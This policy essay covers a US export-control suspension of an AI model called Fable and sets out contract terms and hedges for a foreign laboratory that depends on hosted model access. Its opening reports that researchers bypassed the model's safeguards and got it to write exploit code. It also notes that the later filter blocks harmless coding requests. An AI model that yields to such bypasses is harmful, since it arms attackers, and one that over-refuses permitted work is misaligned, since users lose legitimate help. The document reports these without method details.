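The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only when it refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him as saying the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

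In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer argues that if officials think foreigners could obtain a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical evidence later. This is reasonable while nobody knows how serious a flaw is, but Anthropic's later findings make this one look minor. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though it had spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon.

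Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. CyberScoop expected the filter to make Fable harder to use for defending computer systems.

It is doubtful that export law covers ordinary use of a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a release of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, design or source code.

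The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can recover some of the source code from it. Rozenshtein also considers the argument that answers useful for building cyber weapons could themselves be controlled technology. That argument would more easily justify blocking particular answers than banning every foreigner from the model.

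A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. Congress could settle the wider question of remote access through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January. The bill had not become law by November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The law is clearer about deeper access. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, so a laboratory that has a copy of the weights, or whose researchers can read them on the provider's machines, would be easier to restrict than one that only receives answers. Teaching could also be restricted, because a conversation can count as a release of technology. If the government put training methods on its control list, it would have a stronger case for restricting an engineer's lesson than a chatbot's reply.

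Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so under a law with clear and public procedures. The company warned that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow flaw, nearly all new releases would stop. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign staff could shut out researchers needed to fix a fault and, in the long run, make it hard for American companies to recruit abroad.

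Allies were shut out along with everyone else. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel argues that the order gave other countries a reason to build their own models or turn to open ones, including Chinese ones. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit that June without a firm result. Hurel contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand access to a model. The EU is asking for that access to inspect models, though, rather than to decide who may use them.

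Sacks, who had defended the June order, warned in July that too much bureaucracy could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. The government has to weigh that risk against the harm a flawed model could do, and outsiders can't judge how well it does so while the criteria are secret.

### What an interruption would do to the laboratory

If the forty researchers were foreign nationals under American law, another order like the one in June would cut off all of them at once. It might also cut off the engineers the provider had assigned to teach them, if those engineers weren't American citizens or permanent residents.

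Nobody knew on 12 June that the shutdown would last only 19 days, a gap that would hardly matter in a twelve-month programme. A director who does not know how long a shutdown will last has to decide whether to wait, retrain staff on another model or release them to other work. The disruption would be greater for a project that compares the same model in spring and autumn, since the provider might change the model's safeguards before bringing it back, as Anthropic did.

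Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every internal tool that could call a restricted model, including those that do so automatically, and to record when they suspended access and what they used instead. The laboratory could also switch off the provider's model for one unannounced day each quarter so that researchers learn which of their scripts depend on it.

### Hedges against losing access

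Leicht proposes trading cheap energy for guaranteed access. This proposal is weaker when the provider's own government orders the suspension, because contracts often excuse a party that the law prevents from performing. The host should therefore make the energy terms depend on continued access, whatever the reason for a suspension.

A discount on electricity may not be enough. If a country offers a 100-megawatt data centre $20 off per megawatt-hour, the discount is worth about $17.5 million a year under continuous use, which a frontier company could easily give up. A threat to cut the power is more serious, but carrying it out would also stop any service the data centre provides to local hospitals and businesses.

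The November chip rule adds another difficulty in the five countries it names. An American company can still equip its own data centre there without the new destination licence if its supplier files monthly reports, but a local partner would need a licence. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing problems can disrupt projects and reduce the value of their collateral. A country could spend years on a data centre that doesn't open in time to give it any leverage.

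A downloaded open-weight model is a simpler hedge, since a government can't cut off access to it by writing to a provider. Open models also appear to be exempt from the August review framework. Hurel notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. The laboratory should choose its fallback before it needs one, store a copy, and test it every few months on the same tasks as the provider's model. An open model would let the researchers keep practising most of what they do in using, testing and adapting models, but it wouldn't replace the provider's engineers.

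The last hedge is to keep some ability to build AI systems in reserve, as Leicht recommends, although he doesn't think middle powers can solve the problem today by building their own frontier systems. South Korea is paying billions for a national version. For the laboratory, the small training runs already planned for months 8 to 11 would be enough, as long as they run on its own chips and continue after the programme ends. If its country needs American licences for new chips, the laboratory should apply well before its old chips are due to be replaced.

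Companies can also promise to resist shutdown orders. In 2025 Microsoft pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. A lawsuit could easily take longer than the June shutdown did, so the pledge may deter an order but wouldn't keep a laboratory working while the order was in force.

### Terms for the agreement

No provider appears to have published an agreement with a developer in the laboratory's position. The terms proposed here adapt practices from evaluation, cybersecurity and nuclear cooperation, and lawyers in both countries would have to test them.

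The stated purpose should list the projects by name, the expertise each should produce, and the acts that are forbidden. India's promise of peaceful use shows why a general phrase is not enough. Each side should keep its own records of who used the model, which version they used and what they trained. The laboratory should also record everyone who uses its chips, because under the November rule a data centre that can't show who its customers are may have trouble buying more chips.

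Audits should cover both the laboratory and the provider. Twice a year, a reviewer acceptable to both sides could read a sample of the laboratory's logs and training data without passing its unpublished research to the provider. The same reviewer could check that the provider had supplied the agreed version of the model and disclosed every filter that affects the work. The hidden limits on Fable justify asking for this.

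The laboratory should be free to publish its results, including unflattering ones. It could send each paper to the provider 30 days beforehand and treat silence as consent. The provider could ask for the removal of secrets its engineers had marked confidential, or for a delay of up to 90 days while it repairs a dangerous flaw. If they disagree about a removal, the laboratory should be able to say so publicly, as METR can under its agreement with Anthropic.

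Suspension needs different terms for different causes:

| Cause | Notice | What the provider owes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Government order | As much as the law allows, possibly none | Whatever it may disclose of the order, an older model if lawful, and an extension equal to the time lost |
| Security emergency, such as a stolen key | None, but a written reason within a day | Access for unaffected staff, and a review within five working days |
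| Suspected breach | Five working days to reply | A lower level of access until the outside reviewer decides |
| Retirement of the model | Six months | The old version until current projects end, or a successor that the laboratory has tested |

The older model matters because the June order left Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models available. The laboratory should test its projects on the named substitute at the start. It should also keep its own copies of its data, instructions and test results so it doesn't lose them if it loses its accounts.

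Supervised access could also make a suspension narrower. Anthropic shut everyone out because it couldn't check its users' nationalities, but a provider could easily hold that information for forty named people. This wouldn't help a laboratory whose staff are all covered by an order, though it could let the unaffected members of a mixed team keep working.

The agreement also has to settle who keeps what the researchers make. A fine-tuned version of the provider's model should stay on the provider's servers, since it contains most of the original. The laboratory should keep the training examples and the record of settings, which it could apply to an open model later. When access ends, the provider could hold the fine-tuned version for 60 days while the laboratory tests its replacement, and then delete it. The laboratory should own any models it trained from scratch within the agreed limits.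 If the provider allowed it to distil an older model, the agreement should specify whether the laboratory may use the result after the project, and whether it may share or sell it.

The grounds for withdrawing access should be a closed list. It could include lending accounts to outsiders, forbidden distillation, repeated security failures, false statements about funders or partners, and a legal ban that lasts longer than six months. The provider shouldn't be able to end a project midway because its business plans have changed. It may decline to renew, but six months' notice would let the laboratory finish its work. Existing programmes give providers much wider discretion, so the laboratory may have to accept a shorter term in return.

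### When the laboratory can build a comparable system

If a programme succeeds, the recipient may eventually no longer need it, and the provider will worry about this from the beginning. The two sides should define what counts as a "comparable" system before they start. The definition could combine a score on a private set of tests, measured against the provider's best public model, with a limit on computing that gives earlier warning.

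Suppose they set the limit at 10²⁴ operations in one training run, 1% of the threshold in the January 2025 rule. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an H100 chip would need almost 700,000 hours, so 1,000 chips would take about a month:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

The laboratory would have to notify the provider before starting a run of that size. A run at this limit would still fall far short of a frontier model, so the two sides would have time to negotiate.

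Crossing the limit shouldn't end the agreement automatically. If the researchers lost help as soon as they crossed it, they would have a reason to hide their progress or split a large run into smaller ones. The provider could stop teaching its own training methods but continue joint testing and incident reviews for another year. In return, the laboratory could commit to an outside safety review before releasing its system. The two could then test each other's models as peers, like OpenAI and Anthropic did.

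The provider may want to forbid the laboratory from ever building a competing system. That would defeat the purpose of access for a laboratory that wants to learn how to build one, and its government probably wouldn't sign. A promise not to sell a general-purpose model for a year after access ends would be easier to accept and enforce.

### What ending access can reverse

Closing the accounts stops further use within minutes, but the effects of earlier use vary in how far anyone can undo them.

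| Effect of access | Can the provider reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | Yes, by closing the accounts and cancelling the keys |
| A fine-tuned version on the provider's servers | Yes, though the laboratory still has the examples and settings |
| Weights in a secure enclave | Partly: it can refuse to renew the key, but can't prove that nobody extracted the weights |
| Weights that the laboratory's staff could read | No, because it can't confirm that they deleted every copy |
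| Saved answers, and models trained on them | No, unless the laboratory gives them up and an auditor finds no others |
| Published results | No |
| Secrets of method | No |
| The researchers' skills | No, though skills fade when people stop using them |

The recipient also faces losses that can't be reversed. If it spent a year building its work around one model and then lost access, restoring access wouldn't recover that year. Even a short-lived government order can do lasting damage to trust, since a ministry that has seen access disappear overnight may fund a national model even after the provider restores access.

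The provider can reduce its risk by granting access in stages. It can begin with hosted use and joint tests, which it can stop at any time, and hold back lessons about its training methods until the laboratory has kept its accounts secure and passed an audit. It should settle any doubts about the laboratory's funders before those lessons begin.
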